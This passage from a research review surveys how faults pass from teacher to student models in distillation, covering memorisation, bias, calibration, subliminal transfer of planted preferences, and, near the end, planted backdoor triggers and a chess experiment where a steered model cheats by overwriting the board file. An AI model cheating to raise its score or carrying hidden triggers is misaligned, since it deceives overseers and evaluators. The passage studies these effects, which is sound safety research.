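The researchers also looked for extractive memorisation, where a model produces the whole translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. In one example, they cut the words about football from the end of a Polish phrase about the team of Trinidad and Tobago, and the model still produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the translations that a model reproduced exactly, such cases were 57% more common in students than in baselines. Students still memorised less than their teachers by both measures.

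Students hallucinated more than baselines too:

- **Repetition.** Translations that repeated a pair of words at least ten times were 31% more common in students than in baselines, though with a wide margin of error and no increase from Polish to English. The teachers produced fewer of these than either small model.
- **Detached translations.** Students were 14% more likely than baselines to give a translation that they also gave for several other sentences. Here the teachers were the worst of the three.

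Changing the teachers gives more direct evidence that the students' repetition depends on the teachers' outputs. Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teachers on examples that the teachers already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the corpus. The rate of repetitive translations fell by 55% in the teachers and 59% in their students. Fine-tuning on random examples raised these rates by 8% and 10%.

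On badly matched sentence pairs, where the corpus translation was often wrong, the students' translations scored higher on an automatic quality measure than both the teachers' and the baselines'. Students also rarely copied translations that their teacher had produced with low confidence. In these cases, the teacher filtered out some of the noise in the corpus, and the student filtered out more.

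### How the type of label could explain the difference

Unlike soft labels, a teacher-written sentence doesn't include the teacher's confidence, so the student gives equal weight to high-confidence and low-confidence translations. In Borkar and colleagues' comparison, the same teacher passed on more of its own memorised passages through hard labels than through soft ones, which supports this explanation.

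The type of label can't explain everything, since their hard-label student still memorised less than its baseline. The amount of original text that reached the students probably matters too. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of their corpus exactly, while the Pythia teacher could recite only 0.33% of its passages. Translation leaves far fewer reasonable continuations than open-ended text, so even a teacher that hasn't memorised a sentence may reproduce it. The translation students also learned only from their teachers and the sentence pairs, whereas the Pythia students had ordinary pre-training first.

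Most pre-training distillation resembles Borkar and colleagues' soft-label experiment. Apple's 2024 recipe is an exception because it combines hard labels with human-written text, and neither study tested that combination.

### Mistakes on hard cases

Distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the hardest classes. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and distilled it into a new network of the same size. The student's average accuracy was 0.4 points higher than that of a network trained without distillation, but its accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower.

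The effect depends on the data. These are the changes that distillation made in several of their experiments, in percentage points:

| Data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.4 | −2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.9 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | +3.3 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10, with some classes made rare | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst class) |
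| CIFAR-100, with some classes made rare | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst class) |
| Adult, a data set about people | +3.1 | −5.9 (Asian men) |

The ten worst classes are picked separately for each model and contain few test images, so a single result could be partly chance. But the researchers tried six combinations of teacher and student size on ImageNet, and results on the worst classes were 0.4 to 3.8 points worse in all six.

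Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to classes where the teacher was confidently wrong. They sorted the classes in the altered CIFAR-100 data into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher on these groups, even though the two networks had the same design. Averaging over examples doesn't remove this kind of systematic error. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026) cite the result in *Iterative Calibration and Learning* as a reason to correct a teacher's bias during distillation.

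Language models may well behave the same way. Lu and Liu's student models improved on average but got worse at HellaSwag, where their teachers were weak. Nobody seems to have grouped a language model's subjects by the teacher's accuracy, as Lukasik and colleagues did with image classes, and compared each group with a baseline.

### Shortcuts and social bias

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, asked whether the effects of debiasing a teacher carry over to its student. Debiasing methods train a model to rely less on shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by the background of the photograph. The researchers applied eight of these methods, as well as ordinary training, to pre-trained language and image models. They then distilled these models into smaller ones, which they compared with models of the same size that had the same debiasing but no teacher.

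Students lost part of their teachers' resistance to shortcuts, especially when they were much smaller than the teacher. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. With the smallest student and ordinary training, a larger teacher widened the gap between accuracy on normal examples and on examples where the shortcut fails, from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Distilled models scored higher than models trained without a teacher on normal examples and about the same, within a point, on examples where shortcuts fail. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the distilled models' wider gap between the two scores that models trained without a teacher are less biased, but it would be more exact to call the two kinds of model equally robust. Distillation passed on the teacher's ordinary accuracy but little of its resistance to shortcuts. If pre-training distillation works the same way, a developer couldn't rely on a debiased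 teacher to produce a debiased student.

Studies of social bias disagree with one another:

- *Gender in language models.* *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that distilled language models were less fair on gender than their teachers.
- *Stereotypes and model size.* *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness* (2022) reports a weak trend in the other direction and describes its evidence as inconclusive. Gender bias fell steadily as models got smaller.
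- *Sentiment in several languages.* According to *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), distillation reduced racial bias in models transferred from one language to another. It often increased gender bias in those models, but reduced it in models trained and used in a single language.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. The compression study counts how often a model prefers a sentence that goes against a stereotype. A weak model that chooses almost at random will do so about half the time and look fair. If size alone changes the score, comparing a small student with a large teacher can't show what distillation did. These results are weak evidence for or against inheritance.

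### Facts

The best measurements of factual knowledge in distilled language models come from He and colleagues, who found that moderate distillation helped recall in students from random weights but hurt it in mid-training. The improvement came from facts that the teacher was sure about, and it disappeared as the teacher became less certain. These are the mid-training scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

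| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Student before mid-training | 52.5 |
| After mid-training on text alone | 56.7 |
| After mid-training with a 7-billion-parameter teacher | 53.9 |
| The teacher | 75.8 |

The teacher knew far more than the student, so inherited false beliefs don't explain the student's poor progress. He et al. attribute it to the order in which models learn. After 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts about which the teacher was most certain, but only 5% of the fifth about which the teacher was least certain. Most of the facts left to learn were therefore ones for which the teacher gave vague probabilities.

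The loss of recall didn't always last. After both students had the same chat training, the one trained on text alone scored 53.3 and the distilled one 51.9. With a 13-billion-parameter teacher, the distilled student scored 54.1, slightly ahead of the student trained on text alone. A smaller pair of models from another family showed the same difference between pre-training and mid-training.

Recall scores measure how often a model answers correctly but don't record its wrong answers, so they can't show whether a student repeats its teacher's mistakes. A student asked for Australia's capital may wrongly answer "Sydney" because its teacher does, or "Melbourne" for a reason unrelated to the teacher.

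### Confidence and hallucination

Calibration is one of the few properties researchers have measured in distilled students that started from random weights. In Anshumann and colleagues' runs, the students' overconfidence came from truncating the teacher's probabilities, not from the teacher itself.

A badly calibrated teacher can pass on its overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answering multiple-choice questions had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate, so most of the excess confidence carried over. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal states and used the classifier's probabilities to train a second student, which was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. Both students learned from the same teacher,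 so the difference in confidence came from the training targets.

Students can also become overconfident even when the teacher's confidence is justified. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) analyses on-policy distillation in which the teacher is given helpful evidence that the student lacks. The student learns to match the teacher's confidence without the evidence that justifies it. This should matter less in pre-training, where both models normally receive the same text, but it could still arise if developers pack documents differently for the two models.

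The evidence on hallucination comes from post-training. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, the students usually failed by guessing confidently. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had trained the teacher to guess rather than express uncertainty, and that the students learned to do the same.

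On reasoning problems, the students often reached the right answer, began checking it unnecessarily and then changed to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89–95% of the time. Distillation had therefore produced a fault the teacher mostly didn't have. Because the study selected questions on which students had got worse, it can't show how common either failure is.

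Evidence from pre-training is missing. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) notes that Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on a larger model's logits without documenting the effect on hallucination, and the paper's own experiments cover only instruction tuning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says it is largely untested whether calibration transfers to smaller agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

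### Which faults shrink, pass or grow

The results don't support a single rule about inherited faults. They vary with the fault, the type of label and the stage of training:

| Fault | Effect of distillation | Students tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text, with soft labels | Shrinks; few of the teacher's own passages carry over | Pre-trained models, including one late in pre-training |
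| Reciting training text, with hard labels | Shrinks in language models, grows in translation | Pre-trained language models; translation models |
| Repetitive translations | Grow | Translation models |
| Errors on the hardest classes | Grow on some data sets | Image classifiers |
| Reliance on shortcuts | About the same on hard cases; the teacher's debiasing is partly lost | Fine-tuned language and image models |
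| Missing facts | Shrink from random weights, grow in mid-training | Language models at both stages |
| Overconfidence | Little change with full probabilities; grows with only the top tokens | Language models from random weights |
| Overconfidence of a badly calibrated teacher | Largely passes to the student | Task-specific models |
| Social bias | Mixed results | Mostly small, older language models |

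Only the rows on missing facts and truncated probabilities include distilled language models that started from random weights. Lu and Liu's benchmark results add some evidence on weak skills during pre-training. None of this work tracks a particular false belief or stereotype from teacher to student and compares the result with a baseline.

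## Experiments with planted preferences

To test whether a single trait passes from teacher to student, researchers give the teacher an arbitrary preference, such as a love of cats, and train a student on its outputs. They compare this student with one whose teacher had no such preference. In most of these experiments, the training text is unrelated to the preference, so if the student picks it up, it does so through subliminal learning.

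### The first study

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
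4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

The student named cats more often than before, and sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model from Alibaba, Cloud and colleagues found the effect for only four animals.

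There was also little transfer between models with different starting weights, which fits the paper's theorem about shared initialisation. Most pre-training distillation uses a teacher and student with different starting weights too, but this may not protect the student from subliminal learning. The students in these experiments were trained only on number sequences, whereas in pre-training distillation the student is also trained on the probability that the teacher gives to "cat" at every position in the text.

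### Planting a preference in a base model

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo tested both kinds of training in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used base models, mostly Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters.

For the hard-label experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a student trained on 10,000 of its continuations. A control student trained on numbers from the unmodified base model. The students used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix.

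The researchers measured the preference as the probability of the animal's name after 50 new sentences of the same kind. Before any fine-tuning, the 160-million-parameter models gave each animal used a probability of between 0.1% and 1.2%. When teacher and student came from the same base model, the teacher's animal gained 29 to 47 percentage points over the control, depending on the animal. Nine other animals together lost 1 or 2 points. After unrelated openings such as "The capital of France is", the teacher's animal gained only about 2 points, so the student hadn't simply learned to output the animal's name everywhere.

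The researchers then varied what teacher and student had in common. They tried many training settings for each pair of models, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for that pair:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
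| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |
| Same OLMo-1B model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo-1B, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

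Chance can't explain these counts. In the fourth row, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, whereas with randomly shuffled labels the count exceeded 586 only 5% of the time. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights, even when the training data is only numbers.

But transfer between different models was usually weak. The median gain of 0.8 points covers only the one fifth of students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical gain. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to come after long training on numbers, which damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text. The damage was much smaller in OLMo students.

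Three published Pythia variants were supposed to have different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that they had the same weights as the original from the first step onward. They therefore pre-trained new models for the comparison of starting weights in the third row. Sharing starting weights helped transfer more than sharing the order of the data in Pythia, but made no detectable difference in OLMo.

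### What the numbers carry

Part of the signal is in how often individual numbers appear. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's continuations. They then took sequences from the unmodified model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection to the prompt. Pythia students trained on the resulting sequences still acquired 40–92% as much of the preference as those trained on the teacher's own sequences.

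The comparison somewhat favours the random draws because the artificial sequences had about ten numbers, while these teachers usually stopped after about one. The students therefore got more draws from the same distribution. With one number per artificial sequence, the share for dogs in Pythia-160M fell from 62% to 29%. In OLMo, even the long artificial sequences kept only 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so how much of the signal is in the order probably varies by model.

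### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The soft-label experiments are closer to pre-training distillation. The teacher learned its preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents in the style of web pages, encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts and forum posts. Each document mentioned in passing that people are especially fond of bears. In one, children at an autumn festival carry lanterns shaped like animals, and the bears are the consistent favourite. This training raised Pythia-160M's probability for "bear" on the preference sentences from 0.1% to 27.6%.

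For the controls, the researchers fine-tuned a placebo teacher on similar documents in which the passing detail was neutral, such as a model lighthouse on a library shelf. This is a better control than an unmodified teacher because fine-tuning on synthetic documents can itself change a model.

The student generated continuations of up to 128 tokens for 20,000 openings from the Pile, Pythia's pre-training corpus. At each position, it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary, using reverse KL. This on-policy distillation used at most 2.6 million generated tokens.

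A filter removed every continuation that mentioned the target animal, words associated with it or any other animal on a long list. It rejected about 25% of the continuations from students of biased teachers and 4% of those from the controls. A larger model then checked a sample of the remaining continuations and found a reference to the target animal in only 0.29% of the students' and 0.09% of the controls'.

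The students picked up the preferences quickly. After about 5,000 continuations, the median student of the same base model had gained 9 to 31 points over its control, depending on the animal. Variety in the text hardly mattered. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000 different texts.

In the appendix variation closest to pre-training distillation, the students trained on the real text that followed each opening instead of writing their own continuations. The loss was forward KL, which is the usual loss for pre-training distillation at α = 1. The setup was pre-training distillation on a very small scale, except that the students were already pre-trained and learned through LoRA. Every student came to favour bears more than its control did.

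### Transfer between different models

With soft labels, a student no longer needed to resemble its teacher to pick up the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues paired ten versions of Pythia-160M as teacher and student in all 100 combinations, testing planted preferences for bears and for lions. Every student ended with a stronger preference for the planted animal than its control did, and students that shared the teacher's base model did not pick up the preference more strongly than the others.

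The researchers also tested 30 teacher-student pairs in which the models differed in size or family, including Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, an OLMo model from AMD, and two generations of Qwen. They counted the preference as passed on if the student's average gain was at least 2 points and the confidence interval was above zero. 26 pairs met this criterion. In 13 pairs, the student gained more from its paired teacher than from a teacher made from its own base model. The paired teacher had the weaker preference in five of those 13.

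In all four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least 1 billion parameters. Pythia-160M could pass its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but it acquired little from any of them. The size ratio doesn't explain this asymmetry, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B differ by about the same factor as Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, yet transfer was clearly lopsided only in the smaller pair. Using a large teacher and a small student, as pre-training distillation normally does, may therefore not be enough to prevent transfer.

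### Removing the animal from the loss

Starting weights matter a lot for numbers but little for probabilities, probably because soft labels include the trait itself. If the biased teacher gives "bear" slightly too much probability after "She gave the child a toy", the student learns that bias directly, even if the text continues with "truck". This is the ordinary inheritance that the mixture formula describes, and it doesn't require the two networks to be similar.

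An experiment with truncated probabilities supports this. The loss kept only the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position, and the researchers then removed 43 tokens for ten animals from both models' probabilities. With K = 10 and the same base model for teacher and student, transfer of the bear preference fell sharply but stayed above the control. There was almost no transfer when the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was Pythia-410M.

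In this test, nearly all of the transfer between different models depended on the animals' names, while some of the transfer between copies of the same model came through other tokens. That portion may have a fairly ordinary explanation, because the loss still included other words related to bears and a few two-token spellings of the animal's name.

The bear preference in Pythia-160M transferred most strongly when the loss kept only 5 to 30 of the teacher's token probabilities, which also saves storage, and less strongly when it kept all 50,304. Truncation might have been expected to remove a faint preference, since "bear" is rarely among the most likely next words. But the biased teacher put bear-related words in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the unmodified model did, so truncation left many of them in.

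The bias that Anshumann and colleagues identified probably adds to this, because it inflates the student's target for "bear" wherever truncation keeps that token. Truncation also made the students worse at predicting text. At K = 1, the students in the main comparison had more than five times their original perplexity, and the researchers excluded those students. A developer therefore can't rely on truncating the logits to remove a hidden preference, and doing so may strengthen it.

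### A teacher's preference doesn't fully predict the student's

Tang and colleagues show that the strength of a teacher's preference can be a misleading guide to how much of it a student will inherit. They made three versions of the bear documents, with the remark about bears always in the first quarter, the middle or the last quarter. Teachers trained on the first-quarter and last-quarter versions had about equally strong preferences for bears, but students inherited far less of the preference from the first-quarter teachers.

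The researchers don't give a cause, but the position of the remark may explain it. Their example documents run to roughly 150–200 words, so a remark in the first quarter falls within about the first 60 tokens. The student's loss began only after the 64-token opening, by which point such a teacher may have been less likely to mention bears.

Wording also affected transfer, and documents that praised bears in the first person produced the most biased teacher but the least transfer. When the researchers deleted the remark from a growing share of the documents, transfer fell steadily, but the teacher's measured preference hardly changed until fewer than a quarter of the documents still contained it. These tests used one animal and one small model, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere. A more direct check would be to compare the teacher's probabilities with an unbiased model's on the text the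 student will train on.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

Pre-training updates all of a model's weights, whereas most experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights. LoRA at rank 8 instead trains two thin matrices with 65,536 weights between them and adds their product to the original matrix. This restriction might force the student to learn a shortcut, such as a general preference for cats that happens to produce the numbers in its training data.

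Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on this restriction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on number sequences at many ranks. The effect rose with rank and then fell, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. The cat preference was strongest at rank 8 and the eagle preference at rank 64.

They also found that it depended heavily on the prompt. These are the percentages of answers that named the wolf after training at rank 32, when the student's system prompt said that it was Qwen, said that it was ChatGPT, or was empty:

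| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The model's baseline rate was 8.9%. A student trained as ChatGPT chose the wolf almost every time when tested as ChatGPT, and almost never when tested as Qwen. The researchers then switched the LoRA additions on and off at individual tokens. Switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching them on at every other token produced very little. The student had attached the preference to text that appeared in every training example.

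In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how the student acquires the preference. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes internally, to change its behaviour. The team measured the average shift that the prompt about loving cats causes in the teacher's activations, and treated it as a steering vector. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted in an increasingly similar direction.

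The researchers' interventions suggest that this vector accounts for most of the preference's transfer. Students no longer acquired the preference when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, but they did acquire it when the researchers added the vector to a teacher with no special prompt. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference, but not all.

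On this account, a vector for "cat" makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes unrelated outputs, such as which number comes next. Filtering removes the talk of cats from the training data but leaves the changed numbers. In learning to reproduce those numbers, the student learns the vector, so it also starts talking about cats. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired preferences for those whose vectors most changed the untrained model's answers. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer.

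Blank and colleagues think that preferences don't pass between models because a vector's side effects are specific to each model. They tested this indirectly, by checking whether vectors from Qwen and OLMo each helped their own model predict numbers written by the other. The OLMo vectors made OLMo's predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. The researchers didn't train a student on another model's numbers, so their result doesn't contradict the weak transfer that Tang and colleagues observed between Pythia and OLMo.

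The studies disagree more directly about training methods:

| Training on number sequences | Nief and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with an Adam-type optimiser | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| LoRA with plain gradient descent | Transfer | No transfer | Transfer |
| All weights with an Adam-type optimiser | No transfer | No transfer | No transfer |
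| All weights with plain gradient descent | Not reported | No transfer | Transfer, but weaker |

Adam-type optimisers adjust the step size separately for each weight, while plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of them. The disagreement in the second row probably comes from tuning, because the best learning rate for plain gradient descent in Pythia was several hundred times the best one for AdamW.

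The last row shows that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, though the demonstration isn't very practical. In the students that acquired the preference in these long runs, loss on ordinary text rose by about 1 to 4, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 3 to 55. One of the five dog students at the chosen learning rate ended up no better at predicting text than a model that uses only the overall frequency of each token.

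Pre-training normally matches the third row, where all three studies found no transfer. But their students were trained on only about 10,000 short sequences. Tang and colleagues cite a report of transfer when all weights were trained on far more data, and pre-training uses more data than any of these experiments. They also cite a case of transfer with Adam in which the teacher's bias came from a steering vector.

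The dispute over prompts matters less for pre-training. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they trained Qwen without its chat template, the standard markers around each message. But Pythia has no chat template, and its students still acquired preferences from plain text.

These results all concern hidden signals in numbers. A student trained on probabilities can also learn the preference directly from the animal's token, and there's no obvious reason why that should require LoRA. In ordinary pre-training distillation, students learn to match a teacher's probabilities when all their weights are trained. But the soft-label students in Tang and colleagues' study all used LoRA, so the study doesn't show that students trained without it would learn a planted preference this way.

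### Related preferences

Checking only for the planted preference can miss part of what a student has learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal from lists of 30, and measured how each student's probabilities changed for everything on the list. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, their measure is

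SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

where "before" and "after" refer to the student's training. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than its probability of "emerald".

In 678 (75%) of the 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 (56%), at least one of those answers belonged to the same group as the trait, such as the same family of colours. The planted trait still came first in about 25% of cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected from a random choice among 30 answers.

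The measure favours rare answers, so one that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% scores higher than one that rises from 10% to 50%. This doesn't fully explain Zhao and Zhong's result, because they report that other answers also frequently beat the planted one on final probability. But it may help reconcile their result with the Pythia result, where no other animal gained more than 1.7 points when teacher and student were the same model. Even a gain that small can multiply the probability of a rare answer several times.

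The grouping appeared in all 30 conditions, which covered several open chat models and teachers that wrote numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, maths solutions or computer code. Some students learned from sampled answers and others from the teacher's probabilities. The results also partly support the steering-vector account. In twelve settings with Qwen2.5, the effect of adding a teacher's vector to the untrained model correlated with the changes in the trained students, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.81. Measures based on links between particular numbers and particular answers did much worse. Zhao and Zhong always used the same starting model for teacher and student, so it isn't known whether a preference spreads to its neighbours in the same way between different models.

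### When a student becomes able to acquire a preference

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its pre-training. Tang and colleagues used these checkpoints to find out when subliminal learning becomes possible. They turned each checkpoint into a teacher and also used each one as a student.

With number sequences, transfer was weak for much of pre-training and then rose sharply, at a time that varied between models. The teachers weren't the obvious cause, since even early checkpoints learned the planted preference almost perfectly. By pairing teachers and students from different checkpoints, the researchers could separate the two roles. They fitted the formula

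transfer ≈ a_t × b_s

where a_t depends only on the teacher's checkpoint t and b_s only on the student's checkpoint s. It explained 85–97% of the variation in thirteen sets of Pythia experiments. Some checkpoints were good teachers and poor students. Numbers from a teacher at step 85,000, for example, had more effect on later students than on a student from step 85,000.

With soft labels, models became able to acquire the preference much earlier, between steps 2,000 and 4,000. This held for models with the same or different starting weights, data order and corpus. A teacher made from the checkpoint at step 2,000 could pass its preference to students from late in pre-training. Late teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000.

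Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so these steps are roughly 4 and 8 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run. If a student distilled from the first step of its training developed in the same way, it would be insensitive to the teacher's preference for only the first 1–3% of such a run, which is too short to offer much protection. For a student trained on 2 trillion tokens, like the smaller Gemma 2 model, 8 billion tokens is 0.4% of training.

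This timetable is uncertain for two reasons. The students had reached step 2,000 by ordinary pre-training, and a student that learned from a teacher's probabilities from the beginning might become sensitive earlier or later than that. The test was also very short, at 2.6 million tokens, which is only slightly more than one step of Pythia's pre-training uses. A student that acquired almost nothing from so few tokens might still acquire a preference from several billion.

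An early checkpoint may also be too weak to show a preference, however it is trained. Even the teachers in the soft-label experiments, which learned from thousands of documents that openly mention bears, were still developing their preference over the same early checkpoints. A student's failure to show the preference at this stage may therefore reflect its limited ability to complete a sentence about favourite animals more than any limit of distillation.

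The main limit of all four studies is that their language-model students were already pre-trained before distillation from the biased teacher began. None started from random weights and learned from a biased teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training. Testing this would require two students with the same starting weights, text and data order, one with a biased teacher and the other with a placebo teacher. The experiment looks feasible at a small scale. Tang and colleagues pre-trained seven models of 160 million parameters, each on one machine with eight GPUs, and running a teacher of the same size would add about a third to the compute.

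This experiment could test the mixture formula. Suppose the teacher gives "bear" a probability of 27.6% after a preference sentence, and the text supports only 0.1%. The formula then predicts that an unlimited student will end at about 14% with α = 0.5 and about 25% with α = 0.9.

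## Experiments with planted skills, triggers and cheating

A love of cats is a poor proxy for the faults that matter most to safety. A single sentence in a prompt can produce it, and asking the student about animals is enough to reveal it. A dangerous fault is likely to be harder to find. For example, a reward-seeking model might behave well in nearly every conversation and cheat only on tasks where cheating would raise its score. Such a fault requires a behaviour, a condition that triggers it and the skill to carry it out.

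*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, conditions and cheating in separate experiments. In each, the student trained on text unrelated to what the researchers had planted in the teacher. In the main experiments, teacher and student started as the same Qwen model, and the researchers trained every student with LoRA.

### An arbitrary function

The researchers first wanted a skill that the student couldn't already have, so they made a tiny neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The 35-billion-parameter teacher learned to predict this network's outputs by going through 50,000 examples five times.

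The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests. The researchers removed any text that contained digits or words from the task. They trained one student to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, after removing digits and number words from those too. Another student trained only on the tokens the teacher had written. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain:

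| Predictor | R² on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.38 |
| Linear formula fitted to the task's examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0.00 |

Before training, the model answered in the right format, four whole numbers, only 0.1% of the time, whereas both students always did after training. The sampled tokens had therefore passed on the format but nothing useful about the function.

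This was the best result from three random networks. On the other two, the students scored 0.25 and 0.21, slightly below the linear formulas at 0.26 and 0.27. They still learned a good deal for students that never saw an example of the task, but the evidence that students learn more than a rough linear approximation is weaker than the main result suggests. That evidence comes partly from one of the four outputs, which a linear formula predicts badly and all three students predicted better.

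To test whether Blank and colleagues' steering-vector account could explain this result, Dubiński and colleagues trained a single steering vector directly on the task. It matched the student on ordinary inputs, with an R² of 0.39. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's R² fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. The student had apparently learned something that one vector at one layer can't reproduce.

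### Counting letters

The model already had the next skill in a weak form. When asked how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 mostly unfamiliar words, Qwen was right 27.3% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the teacher's score to 95.2%. A student trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests scored 59.8%, so it gained nearly half as much as the teacher had. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

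This student learned from sampled tokens alone, so skills can sometimes transfer without the teacher's probabilities. But the result depended heavily on which layers LoRA was applied to. The student reached 59.8% with LoRA only on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and 44.1% with LoRA on all layers.

The researchers also tried the same kind of training on a model from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.8% before the training and 9.5% after. The test has 11 equally common answers, so guessing scores about 9%. Nemotron had no counting skill to strengthen, which could explain the failure just as well as the difference in base model.

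### French after a female name

A trigger is a feature of the input that activates a planted behaviour, and researchers call the combination a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained three 9-billion-parameter teacher models to answer in French if the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others.

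Each student trained on about 90,000 of its teacher's number sequences, matching the teacher's probabilities only for tokens that can appear in such sequences, so the loss included no French words or names. The students still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names. They did so on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name, so a test without female names would have missed this behaviour. They also answered in French when prompts used female names that the teacher hadn't trained on (20.2%) or a new style of prompt (17.3%).

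The three students varied widely around this average, scoring 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. The researchers kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which probably strengthened the effect. When they applied LoRA to all layers at rank 8 or 32, the rate never rose above 1.0%.

Training on sampled tokens could also transfer the rule, but it took far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. That student had a different kind of teacher and different LoRA settings, so the factor of 50 is only a rough estimate of the advantage of training on probabilities.

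### Cheating at chess

In the last experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model played chess against a program and could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that recorded the board. The researchers found a steering vector that made the teacher try to cheat in nearly every game, and the teacher won 90.6% of the games.

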